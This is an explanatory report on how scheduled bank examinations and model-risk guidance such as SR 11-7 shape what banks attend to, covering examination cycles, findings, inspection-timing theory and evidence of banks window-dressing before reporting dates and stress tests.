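# How scheduled bank examinations shape which model and AI risks firms attend to

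## How bank examinations and model validation work

A bank examination is an inspection in which government supervisors check whether a bank's managers run it safely and obey banking law. Three federal agencies conduct these examinations in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve examines state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines the other insured state banks. This kind of supervision differs from regulation, which is the writing and enforcing of rules. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Hsu (2024), then acting head of the OCC, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving.

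Much of what examiners review is quantitative models, which banks use to decide who gets a loan, estimate how much a trading position could lose and work out how much capital to hold. Examiners seldom rebuild a model themselves. They mostly assess how the bank manages *model risk*, the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, by reading the bank's own documents and talking to its staff. Banks know roughly when examiners will arrive and what they will want to read, so the schedule and the document list have some influence on where a bank puts its effort.

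### How often examiners come

Each agency must conduct a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank it supervises at least once every 12 months, according to *Bank Supervision* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Smaller banks can go 18 months between examinations if they are well capitalized and well managed and hold one of the top two ratings. The agencies also consider whether a bank is under a formal enforcement action.

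The asset limit for the 18-month examination cycle has risen twelvefold in ten years. A 2016 rule raised it from $500 million to $1 billion, making an estimated 611 institutions eligible (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). Congress raised it to $3 billion in 2018, and the agencies argued then that six more months between examinations should not noticeably increase the risk of failure at small banks with simple business (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). In September 2026, a new housing law doubled the limit to $6 billion (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that as many as 188 more banks may qualify. The OCC has gone further for community banks. Since January 2026, it has dropped every examination requirement that the law does not impose and let examiners decide the scope of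 examinations (American Banker, *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks*).

Between visits, the agencies monitor banks remotely. GAO describes this monitoring as tracking financial condition, so it would presumably detect a faulty model change only after the errors had affected the bank's accounts.

Regulators supervise the largest banks continuously instead of conducting a single annual examination. A team of examiners, often with desks inside the bank, receives board minutes, risk reports and other internal information all year and carries out "target" examinations of particular areas. Each target examination ends in a letter, and a full report follows at the end of the cycle. In 2018 the OCC's large-bank program covered 149 institutions, including branches of foreign banks, and the FDIC's covered 38. Hsu explained that since the 2008 crisis the OCC has also given more weight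 to horizontal teams, whose specialists in areas such as liquidity or cyber risk compare one practice across several banks. Examiners receive information constantly, but they look closely at a particular model only when somebody decides to examine it.

### One examination from planning to closure

The first planning step in the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a module of instructions for its examiners, was to search earlier examination reports and working papers, the planning memorandum, internal and external audit reports and the correspondence on file for model problems already raised. This step drew examiners' attention to those problems before any risk that nobody had yet written down.

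The lead examiner then sends a request letter listing the documents the bank must hand over. For models, these would normally include the list of models in use, the policies, recent validation reports and the minutes of whatever committee approves models. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reported in July that the agencies would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive documents, with on-site reading as one alternative.

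Examiners then choose some models or loans to review closely and interview the people responsible for them. Hsu listed "a nose for b.s." among the skills the job requires and compared the work to investigative journalism. He also said that when a bank failure brings public criticism, supervisors grow cautious and fall back on preapproved checklists, which give every item the same weight regardless of the risk involved.

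The visit ends with an exit meeting, where examiners tell managers what they expect to write. Regional and headquarters officials review the conclusions before they become final. The bank then receives a report of examination, or a supervisory letter if the work covered a single area.

The report includes a rating under a system known as CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component gets a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and so does the bank as a whole. The overall score is a judgment, not an average. Poor process can lower a rating without any loss of money. GAO read examination papers from nine large institutions for 2014 to 2016 and found at least four where examiners had marked down management for weak risk management, independently of the bank's finances. Nine banks cannot show how common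 this was, but they do show that a bank had reason to care about its paperwork even in a good year. (The agencies proposed in May 2026 to tie ratings more closely to financial condition.)

If the report contains findings, the bank must fix them. Managers commit to a plan that sets deadlines and names the people responsible, and the bank's internal auditors usually check the result before the examiners do. Examiners follow up in a special review, in the next scheduled examination of the same area, or through their ongoing contact with the bank. They close the finding when they are satisfied with the fix. At three or more of the nine institutions, examiners refused to close findings because the fix was incomplete or they were not yet sure it would last. The OCC and FDIC conceded in the Federal Register (2026) that examiners have often kept findings open long after the bank finished the work,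 to see whether the fix would last.

### What a finding costs, and where it can lead

The standard finding is the matter requiring attention, or MRA. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent form, the matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). It covers significant risks to a bank's safety, significant breaches of law, serious potential harm to consumers, and earlier criticisms that have become more important because the bank did too little about them. The FDIC long called its serious findings "matters requiring board attention". A supervisory observation is less serious than any of these, and the bank is free to ignore it. The OCC and FDIC narrowed the grounds for an MRA from November 2, 2026, a change covered in a later section.

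OCC examiners write a matter requiring attention (MRA) around "five c's": the concern, its cause, the consequences of doing nothing, the corrective action and the bank's commitment to it. The cause is the easiest to leave out. The OCC issued its first MRA on sales practices at Wells Fargo in 2010, and an internal OCC review later found that the MRA did not identify a root cause or who was responsible. The OCC did not take enforcement action over those practices until 2016. GAO found that the Federal Reserve did not require its examiners to identify causes. Federal Reserve staff thought the bank was better placed to do so.

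Fixing an MRA takes money and a good deal of senior people's time. In the Federal Register, the OCC listed the expenses: new hires, training, management and board time, internal audit work, further meetings with examiners and sometimes new computer systems. Many banks also hire consultants, at $300 to $1,200 an hour for the top firms and $150 to $300 for lesser ones. Those rates come from consultants' websites, one of them dated 2019, so they are a rough guide. The OCC expects that issuing fewer MRAs will save the 986 institutions it supervises a total of more than $100 million a year. That averages about $100,000 each, although the burden surely falls very unevenly. The FDIC added that criticism from examiners may also lead a bank to drop a line of business altogether, a cost it could not measure.

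A bank that responds too slowly or too weakly risks enforcement. This can be informal, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific repairs, or formal, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine. According to GAO, about 2,300 of the OCC's MRA concerns, or 10 percent, led to enforcement between 2012 and 2016. The FDIC and OCC had fairly detailed criteria for escalating a concern to enforcement, while the Federal Reserve relied on judgment. Under the 2026 rule, failure to fix an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, the legal ground for many enforcement actions, so the OCC and FDIC must show more than that failure.

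The number of findings fell every year from 2012 to 2016 at all three agencies. Governance and management were prominent throughout. They made up about 19 percent of the Federal Reserve's MRAs, its largest category, and about 11 percent of the OCC's, where credit led with 37 percent. The average time to close a finding fell too:

| Type of finding | Days to close, 2012 | Days to close, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
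| Federal Reserve, corporate governance | 568 | 155 |
| Federal Reserve, credit risk management | 431 | 246 |
| OCC, enterprise governance and operations | 517 | 245 |
| OCC, credit | 445 | 241 |

These averages exclude findings that were still open, so they may make the banks look somewhat better than they were. Individual times also varied widely. The OCC closed one governance concern in 7 days and another in 1,724, which is more than four years. More recently, in November 2018, the Federal Reserve reported that governance and controls accounted for about 70 percent of outstanding findings at the large and foreign banks it supervises, excluding the very largest group, according to the same review.

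### What the 2011 guidance asked of models

For fifteen years, American examiners judged banks' models against one document, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote it, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinion, as long as the output was a number. Model risk came from errors in a model or from using a sound model for something it was not built to do. The risk grew with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, how widely it was used and how large its effects could be.

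The main defense was validation, an independent check that a model is sound, works as intended and serves its stated purpose. Validation had three parts and applied to models such as one that forecasts the share of a bank's mortgage borrowers who will default in the coming year.

*Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design. The validator asks whether income, loan size and house prices are sensible predictors of default, whether published research supports the method, and whether the developer's data included a recession.

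*Ongoing monitoring* tracks the model while it is in use. This can reveal, for example, that the bank has begun applying the model to holiday homes, which the developer never considered, or that a data feed has broken. The validator may also run a second model on the same loans and compare the results, a check called benchmarking.

*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's forecasts with what happened. If the model predicted that 2 percent of borrowers would default and 4 percent did, the gap points to a problem with the model. In back-testing, the usual method, the validator compares forecasts with actual results from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. If errors keep exceeding limits that the bank set in advance, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model.

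The three parts follow different schedules. A validator can assess a design before anyone uses the model, but outcomes analysis can't begin until there are results to compare with the model's estimates, and a model of rare, severe losses may go years without a real test. When a bank had too little data for a proper check, SR 11-7 called for it to pay more attention to the model's limitations and tell senior management about them. The guidance also warned that estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic in good times.

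All this rested on a principle that the agencies called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's approval lacks the right incentives, and one whom the trading desk can overrule lacks influence. SR 11-7 therefore called for validators who generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result of the validation. Developers could do some of the testing, provided an independent person reviewed it critically.

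Banks were also to review each model at least once a year, and to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Because more important models were supposed to get more effort, banks commonly sort the inventory into risk tiers and validate the top tier most deeply and most often. The inventory determines what the bank validates, and examiners normally pick their sample of models from it.

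### What a model-risk checklist asks for

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet of more than a hundred pages in its examiners' handbook, was the fullest published set of instructions for examining models. The OCC withdrew it on April 17, 2026, in the bulletin that announced the new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The booklet gave three pages of examination procedures to the quantity of model risk at a bank and 24 to the quality of the bank's management of it. Then came an internal control questionnaire of about 19 pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but the balance is lopsided enough to suggest where an examiner's hours would go. The topics in the booklet, read alongside the expectations in SR 11-7, translate into a list of papers that a bank would want ready:

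| Topic | What SR 11-7 expected | Records an examiner could request |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A board that keeps model risk within its tolerance | Policies, board and committee minutes |
| Inventory | A list of models in use, in development or recently retired | The inventory itself |
| Documentation | Enough detail for an outsider to understand the model and its limits | Development papers and test results |
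| Validation | Independent review of design, use and outcomes | Validation reports and lists of open issues |
| Internal audit | A view of whether the whole framework works | Audit reports |
| Vendors and consultants | Validation of purchased models, and a written scope for outside work | Vendor test results, agreed scopes of work |

Examiners can easily spot and write up a missing validation report, but judging the quality of an existing one requires an examiner who understands the model and has time to read the report properly.

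The checklist did not cover every calculation. The OCC distinguished models from simpler quantitative tools, such as a spreadsheet that adds up figures by fixed rules, and accepted that a bank might control such tools much less strictly. The bank itself determined what counted as a model. That decision affected its workload, and a mistake in it would be the hardest for an outsider to notice. The OCC anticipated this difficulty with artificial intelligence, which banks were already using in 2021 for fraud detection, credit decisions and chatbots. Some AI would meet the definition of a model and some would not, since its output is not always a number. The OCC wrote that in either case a bank should match its controls to the risk of the function that the AI supports.

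## What banks change when they know the examination date

Most of the work that keeps a model sound can wait a few months without visible harm. A bank's accounts will look the same if it postpones a validation, leaves a monitoring report unread or puts off repairing a data feed. Predictable examinations give the bank a reason to do this work late and to start with the parts that produce documents. Economists have modelled this behaviour, and several studies have measured something like it in real banks.

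### How measurement moves effort

The standard account is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the employee works harder on them and less on any unmeasured tasks that compete for the same hours. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get better scores but less of the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't measure. An employer who cares a lot about the unmeasured work may therefore do better to pay a flat wage.

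A bank's validation team faces much the same problem. Examiners can count its finished reports and write a finding if some are missing, but they can't easily count the hours the team spent with traders, learning that the desk had begun using a model on a product the model was never built for. A harsher penalty for missing reports takes hours away from those conversations, even if the team is conscientious.

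Knowing the examination date takes time away from investigating a model's risks only if that work competes with preparing reports for examiners. Sometimes the two help each other, since a validator who has to write a serious report on a model may end up talking to the traders anyway. Whether this happens depends largely on how closely examiners read the report, because a thin one will pass if they only check that it exists.

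### Fixed dates and random dates

The timing of examinations creates a separate difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank saves 4 a month in staff time by neglecting a model. If examiners arrive during a lapse, they always notice it, and their finding costs the bank 60. The bank can fix any lapse within a month.

If examiners come on the same date every year, the bank can neglect the model for 11 months and repair it in the twelfth. It saves 44 in upkeep and avoids the penalty of 60. Raising the penalty, even to 600, makes no difference, because the bank will have repaired the model before the examiners arrive. The bank gains nothing by waiting only if the repair costs at least 44 more than a normal month's upkeep.

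Suppose instead that examiners arrive at random, with a 1-in-12 chance each month. They still come once a year on average, but a month of neglect now costs the bank 60 ÷ 12 = 5 in expected penalties and saves only 4, so the bank does better to keep the model in order all year. If the monthly chance fell to 1 in 18, the expected penalty would drop to about 3.3 and the bank would again gain from neglect, unless the agency raised the penalty for a finding above 72.

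Random examination dates have a serious drawback when a bank is doing its best but has a fault it doesn't know about, such as a data feed that has begun to drop records. If examinations happen on a fixed date each year, the average time between a fault appearing at a random moment and the next examination is 6 months, and the maximum is 12. If they are just as frequent but random, the average is 12 months, because the chance of a visit in the next month is always 1 in 12, however long ago the last one was. For about one fault in eight, the next examination would be more than two years away. About 35 percent of banks would also go a full year without an examination, which US law would not allow for any bank on the 12-month cycle.

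Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out a general version of this trade-off. In their model, a firm's quality switches between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm profits from its reputation, and an inspection reveals its quality to the public. If the regulator mainly needs to motivate effort, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If the regulator mainly needs to learn the firm's condition, fixed dates are better. Restaurant hygiene inspections, for example, are random, while American regulators require aircraft checks at fixed intervals of a few hundred flight hours.

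A regulator that cares about both incentives and information should combine the two policies. After each inspection, it leaves the firm alone for a set period, since little is likely to have changed. When that period ends, it inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool, then picks firms from the pool at random.

The model fits bank supervision only loosely, because its firm worries about its public reputation, whereas American examination ratings are confidential. Still, Varas and colleagues observe that teachers tend to give surprise quizzes on material that students could cram the night before, and to schedule examinations on subjects that take sustained study. This carries over well to banks, which can cram for some parts of a model examination. A bank can rewrite a policy manual in a few weeks, but it cannot honestly produce a year of monthly monitoring results in the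 last month. A fixed examination date should therefore do less damage to a bank's monitoring than to its policy manual.

Ball et al. (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, modelled an agent working on a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. They found that periodic inspections are best if the agent's work mainly speeds up the breakthrough, and random inspections are best if it mainly delays the breakdown. Looking after a bank's models is mostly about preventing breakdowns, so this result favours random examination dates.

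Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, reached the opposite conclusion for firms that report their own lapses. Periodic inspections achieve the most compliance from these firms, and the inspector suspends them while a firm admits to being out of compliance. This could plausibly apply to banks, which record some of their own model problems in the lists of open validation issues that examiners read. How well it describes a particular bank depends on how complete those lists are.

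The largest banks are under continuous supervision, so they have no single examination date to prepare for. But a target examination of a group of models still has a start date and a request letter, and a bank that knows both can prepare as other banks do for a scheduled examination.

### Five predictions about model risk

For model risk, this reasoning leads to five predictions that a bank's records could confirm or contradict:

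1. Effort rises before the date. Banks would finish overdue validations and close open issues in the months before an examination, then slow down once the examiners had left. An even spread of work over the year would count against this.
2. Effort goes to examinable records, meaning the documents, logs, test results and minutes that an examiner can request and read. Banks would give less time to useful work that leaves no such trace.
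3. Cited findings displace uncited risks. A matter requiring attention comes with a deadline, a named person and a follow-up visit. A risk that no examiner has written down has none of these, so it would lose staff to the finding even when it is the larger danger.
4. Activities get classified outside the examined category. Because the bank decides what counts as a model, it would tend to resolve borderline cases in the way that spares it a validation.
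5. Fast changes between dates go unseen. A bank can alter a model's assumptions in an afternoon, and the harm can arrive before the next examination does. Nobody has to be hiding anything for this to happen.

Random examination dates would remove only the rush beforehand. Unannounced examiners would presumably ask for the same documents, follow up the same findings and sample from the same model inventory. They would also miss fast changes at least as often as examiners who come on a fixed date.

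### Evidence that examinations improve banks

Examinations may still do good, but the benefit is hard to measure. Agencies examine riskier banks more often, so a simple comparison of banks examined more and less often would make examinations look harmful.

Rezende and Wu (2012), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the asset limit for the 18-month examination cycle. The limit was $250 million when their 1997–2010 sample began and later rose to $500 million. They kept only banks that met every other condition for the longer cycle, then looked for a jump in results where assets crossed the limit. Banks just below it generally had an examination every 500 to 550 days, and banks just above it every 350 to 400 days. The two groups should otherwise have been similar.

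Their estimates show what happened to banks when the interval between examinations was 100 days shorter:

| Measure | Average in the sample | Change with a 100-day shorter interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 11.3% | +0.92 percentage points |
| Bad loans, as a share of all loans | 1.1% | −0.31 percentage points |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | about 0.4% | −0.05 percentage points |
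| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | about 0.4% | −0.08 percentage points |

Banks also held 0.56 percentage points more capital relative to their risk-weighted assets. The fall in bad loans is more than a quarter of the average, which is surprisingly large for a difference of about three months. Among national banks alone, Rezende and Wu still found a fall in bad loans, but the gain in profit was small and not statistically significant. Their paper is a draft they labelled very preliminary, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

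The estimates come from banks far smaller than the ones newly eligible for the longer cycle. They still fit poorly with the agencies' reassurances when the size limit rose in 2018, although those reassurances were about bank failures, not bad loans.

A much harsher test occurred by accident in 1983, when the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These lenders, also called thrifts, specialized in home mortgages. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions.

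*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. All of them operated under the same federal rules, so the main change was in supervision. After controlling for local conditions and each thrift's finances, the study found that the unsupervised thrifts raised the share of their assets in riskier property investments by about 3.5 percentage points more than the others. By the end of 1985, the gap had passed 7 points. Thrifts' capital at the time averaged only about 3.5 percent of assets, so modest losses on the new loans could have made many of them insolvent.

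The rise stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many thrifts had not had a comprehensive examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions increased 76 percent over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

To test whether the Texas oil and property boom explained the results instead, Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, two states that produced little oil, and found the same pattern. They did not find it among similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reported that failures cost more, partly because the authorities took longer to close insolvent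 thrifts.

These thrifts had lost almost all oversight, including supervisors' informal visits, so the episode is evidence about the amount of supervision, not its timing. It also gives some idea of how quickly a lender can change its behavior. The thrifts took about two years to move several percent of their assets into unfamiliar lending. Property loans take months to arrange, while changing a model takes far less time.

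Examinations also make banks' accounts more accurate. When a bank expects some borrowers to default, it must set money aside, which reduces its reported profit. Managers know their loans better than outsiders do and have a motive to set aside too little. Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, collected 25,514 year-end reports that commercial banks filed for 1996 to 1998 and compared the original figures with the versions on file in May 2000. Banks with weak results were more likely to have understated their losses, and examinations often led banks to restate their figures for the worse, even at highly rated banks, where the trouble was only beginning.

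Restatements probably capture only part of the effect, since many banks would put the correction into their next report instead of restating the old one. The sample also comes from fairly calm years. Gunther and Moore expected the problem to grow in a downturn, when more banks would understate losses and examiners would be busy with banks already in trouble.

Agencies rely on these reports to monitor banks between visits. If the reports are sometimes accurate only after an examination, remote monitoring will be least reliable at the banks that examiners haven't visited for a while. The restatements also make Rezende and Wu's finding that bad loans fell more persuasive. If frequent examinations only forced banks to admit their losses, reported bad loans should have risen. They fell, so the banks were presumably lending more carefully.

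### Evidence that banks time their behaviour

Banks could lend better and keep better accounts while still rushing to prepare before each visit, but the studies above were not designed to detect such a rush. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) came closer to doing so. Many state-chartered banks with good ratings alternate between federal and state examinations on a 12- or 18-month rotation. Because the rotation does not depend on the bank's condition, it works rather like an experiment in which two different examiners assess the same bank.

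Using examinations from 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. Federal examiners accounted for 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. The difference was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgment and would normally reflect how well a bank governs its models. Under federal examiners, banks reported more capital, lower profits and more bad loans. Each extra quarter of federal oversight changed these measures by only 3 to 5 percent of a bank's usual variation (its standard deviation).

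Some of these changes started before the federal examiners arrived. Banks have good reason to prepare for these tougher examiners, because a worse rating can raise their deposit insurance premiums and make mergers harder to get approved. Agarwal and colleagues called this window dressing and judged it limited, since the visits come fairly close together. But the early changes were of the same kind as those banks made under federal examiners, which included admitting to bad loans. This looks more like banks catching up on work they had put off during the lenient period than window dressing.

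The clearest evidence that banks adjust to a known date comes from a reporting date rather than an examination. Under international rules phased in from 2016, the world's most important banks must hold extra capital based on a score that estimates how much damage their failure would do. Regulators calculate the score mostly from figures for the last day of the financial year. They sort banks into bands 100 points wide, and moving up a band adds at least 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets to the capital a bank must hold. A bank slightly below a threshold therefore has a strong incentive to be small on that day.

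*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses quarterly data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. It compares 15 banks that were usually just below a threshold with 55 that were above a threshold or far from one. Its main measure is the notional value of derivatives that banks trade privately with each other and with clients. Notional value is the face amount used to calculate payments, and it is far larger than the money at risk.

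Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end compared with the quarters on either side. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold cut much more, by over 20 percent in 2019, while the other group's cuts stayed about the same. After adjusting for differences in size, business and country, Naylor and colleagues found that the extra cut averaged 8 percentage points. That came to about €30 trillion a year, or around half of the total year-end dip. They put it at roughly 5 percent of global activity, while a later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives a range of 3 to 5 percent.

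These are big movements for an indicator that contributes less than 7 percent of a bank's score. In 2020 and 2021, however, the difference between the groups was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The results for repos, which are short-term loans against securities, were in the same direction but weaker.

Two other studies found similar behaviour. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, calculated quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017. In the last quarter, scores fell by about 2 points at banks with no duty to report them, and by nearly 12 points more than that at the eight banks already subject to the extra capital requirement. Among the banks that had to report their scores, those close to a threshold made larger cuts. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*,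 found that the most important banks reduced their exposures about twice as strongly as others at year-end, then rebuilt them more strongly in the new year, which suggests they had not decided to become smaller permanently.

Banks appear to adjust less for a reporting date when they are measured continuously. Naylor and colleagues describe Aldasoro and co-authors' 2022 study of the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. EU banks could calculate the ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while some other jurisdictions required an average of daily positions. EU banks pulled out of repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those jurisdictions.

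*Unwatched Pollution* (2021), a study of air quality by the economist Eric Zou, has an advantage over all of these studies because it also measures what happened between scheduled checks. Many American air-quality monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou used satellite data to cover the days in between and found that the air was significantly worse when the monitors were off. The gap came mainly from a short-lived drop in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped arrange the drop.

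Work on bank models has no equivalent of the satellite data. None of these studies directly measures how much validation banks do or when they do it, so they support the predictions about model risk only by analogy. The year-end figures may well exaggerate the likely effect on validation. A trading desk can shrink its positions in days and rebuild them just as quickly, whereas a proper validation takes skilled people weeks, and a bank can't hire all the people it would need just for December. On the other hand, postponing a validation leaves no record comparable to the derivatives figures that regulators collect every quarter.

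A direct test would compare the completion dates of validation reports at many banks with the start dates of their examinations. Supervisors could get both sets of dates from documents they already request, but researchers outside the agencies mostly cannot, because examination records are confidential.

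## What examinations of models led banks to build

Two supervisory programmes left a public record of what examiners wanted from banks' models. The Federal Reserve announced each year which large banks' capital plans it had rejected, and gave its reasons. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, inspected models on site at 65 of them and later published the results. A trade association has also surveyed banks on how often they check their models and how many people do the checking. Banks clearly did a lot of work on models in these years, but it is harder to show that examinations caused the work, and harder still to show that the models improved.

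### A capital plan the Federal Reserve could reject

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and how much capital it would have left. The Federal Reserve first ran one on the largest American banks during the financial crisis, in 2009. From 2011 it required large banks to submit annual capital plans, which it reviewed in an exercise called the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR).

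A bank could fail CCAR in two ways. The Federal Reserve could object if the bank's capital would fall below the minimum in the imagined recession. It could also make a *qualitative objection* to how the bank had produced its plan. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019) lists the grounds: unresolved supervisory problems, unreasonable assumptions or methods, and planning that was otherwise unsafe or unlawful. After either kind of objection, the bank could not pay dividends or buy back its shares unless the Federal Reserve agreed in writing. The objection was also public, unlike a matter requiring attention, which is confidential.

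Banks needed models for more than the Federal Reserve's own stress test. Each bank also had to run its own tests, because one recession scenario for all banks can't capture the risks specific to each. It had to design scenarios that would hurt its particular businesses, estimate revenue and losses in each scenario, defend its assumptions, and show that its board had approved the policies behind its capital plan.

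In 2014 the Federal Reserve reviewed 30 banks and objected to five of their capital plans, only one of them for lack of capital. The table uses figures from the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) to show the lowest main capital ratio each bank would reach in the harsher of two recessions, against a minimum of 5 percent.

| Bank | Lowest projected capital ratio | Decision |
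|---|---|---|
| Zions | 4.4% | Objection for lack of capital |
| Bank of America | 5.3%, after reducing its planned payouts | No objection |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Qualitative objection |
| HSBC North America | 6.6% | Qualitative objection |
| Santander Holdings USA | 7.9% | Qualitative objection |
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Qualitative objection |

RBS Citizens had the fifth-highest ratio of all 30 banks. In its press release, RBS Citizens Financial Group (2014) pointed out that it ranked in the top quarter on every capital measure. The Federal Reserve objected anyway because the bank's governance and controls were weak and its methods for estimating revenue and losses were poor. HSBC had similar faults, and Santander had problems in nearly every part of its planning, including its information systems.

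Unlike those three banks, Citigroup had been through the exercise before, and examiners had already told it to fix some of the weaknesses that led to the objection. It still could not project revenue and losses properly for important parts of its global business, and its scenarios did not cover all of its activities. The Federal Reserve said that no single weakness would have justified an objection, but together they made the whole process unreliable.

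All four banks could continue their existing payouts but not increase them. They originally had until June 26 to submit new plans. They asked for more time, apparently because they did not think three months would be enough, and the Federal Reserve moved the deadline to January 5, 2015, when the next year's plans were due anyway (*Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions*, 2014).

The Federal Reserve withdrew the threat of a qualitative objection in stages. In 2017 it exempted smaller banks with simpler businesses. In March 2019 it exempted 13 of the 18 banks in that year's exercise, over the dissent of one governor, Lael Brainard, according to RegReport's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won't use 'qualitative objection'* (2019). For almost all the others, the objection ended on January 1, 2021, after which ordinary examinations would cover capital planning. The ABA Banking Journal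 reported that a separate rule in 2020 replaced the pass-or-fail test with a "stress capital buffer", an extra capital requirement calculated from each bank's test results.

### How much of the work the threat explains

The Federal Reserve said it had wanted the power to object because many banks could not measure their own risks properly during the crisis, and it wanted to give them a strong incentive to learn. By 2018 most of the banks met its expectations for capital planning or came close.

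Some commenters on the 2019 change argued that banks had built large numbers of stress-test models and written extensive documentation just to avoid a public objection. The Federal Reserve expected that removing the threat of a qualitative objection would cut record-keeping for capital planning by 25 percent, from 11,920 hours a year at each bank to 8,920. This is the closest thing to an official estimate of how much work banks did only because of the qualitative objection. It looks more like an assumption than a measurement, though, because 8,920 hours is exactly the figure the Federal Reserve already used for the simpler banks it had exempted in 2017.

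People who worked on the tests gave the threat much of the credit. For *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests* (2019), Kohn and Liang interviewed 17 people, including supervisors, bankers and Federal Reserve economists, some of whom had since left their posts. All thought the tests and the public qualitative assessments had greatly improved risk management. Banks had become better at modelling rare, severe loan losses. They had started to look at risk across the whole institution instead of one division at a time, and boards had become more involved.

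People who had spent years on the tests thought them worthwhile, which is not very surprising. Kohn and Liang also warned that many other rules changed after the crisis, and that banks had become somewhat less willing to take risks without supervisors pushing them. A bank that nearly failed in 2008 had its own reasons to want better loss estimates. The interviews are more persuasive about which part of the exercise mattered, because a bank can want more capital without a public verdict on its planning process.

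### What banks did before a test

The threat of a bad result may have made banks work harder, but it also gave them a reason to look good when they were tested. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared American banks that took the tests with banks that did not. The tested banks lowered their dividends significantly more, according to Sahin (2020), who summarized an earlier version of the paper. A lower dividend does leave the bank with more money, but the bank can raise the dividend again later.

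The European evidence is more detailed. Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj (2025), in *Gaming the test?*, used confidential data from the EU-wide stress tests of 2021 and 2023, which covered 79 and 95 banks. They matched the tested banks with similar banks outside the test and followed both groups' capital ratios, which compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) gave the main figures in a presentation of the same work:

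- Tested banks raised their capital ratios by an average of 0.2 percentage points in the quarter before the test, mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets.
- The quarter of banks that went on to do worst in the test had raised theirs by 2 points.
- The quarter that did best had made no significant change.

The increase went beyond the usual year-end tidying and faded during the test. Weak banks could probably tell they would do badly, since 40 to 50 percent of the worst performers in one test were among the worst in the next. The typical tested bank was about 18 times as large as the typical bank it was matched with, so the comparison depends heavily on the statistical adjustments.

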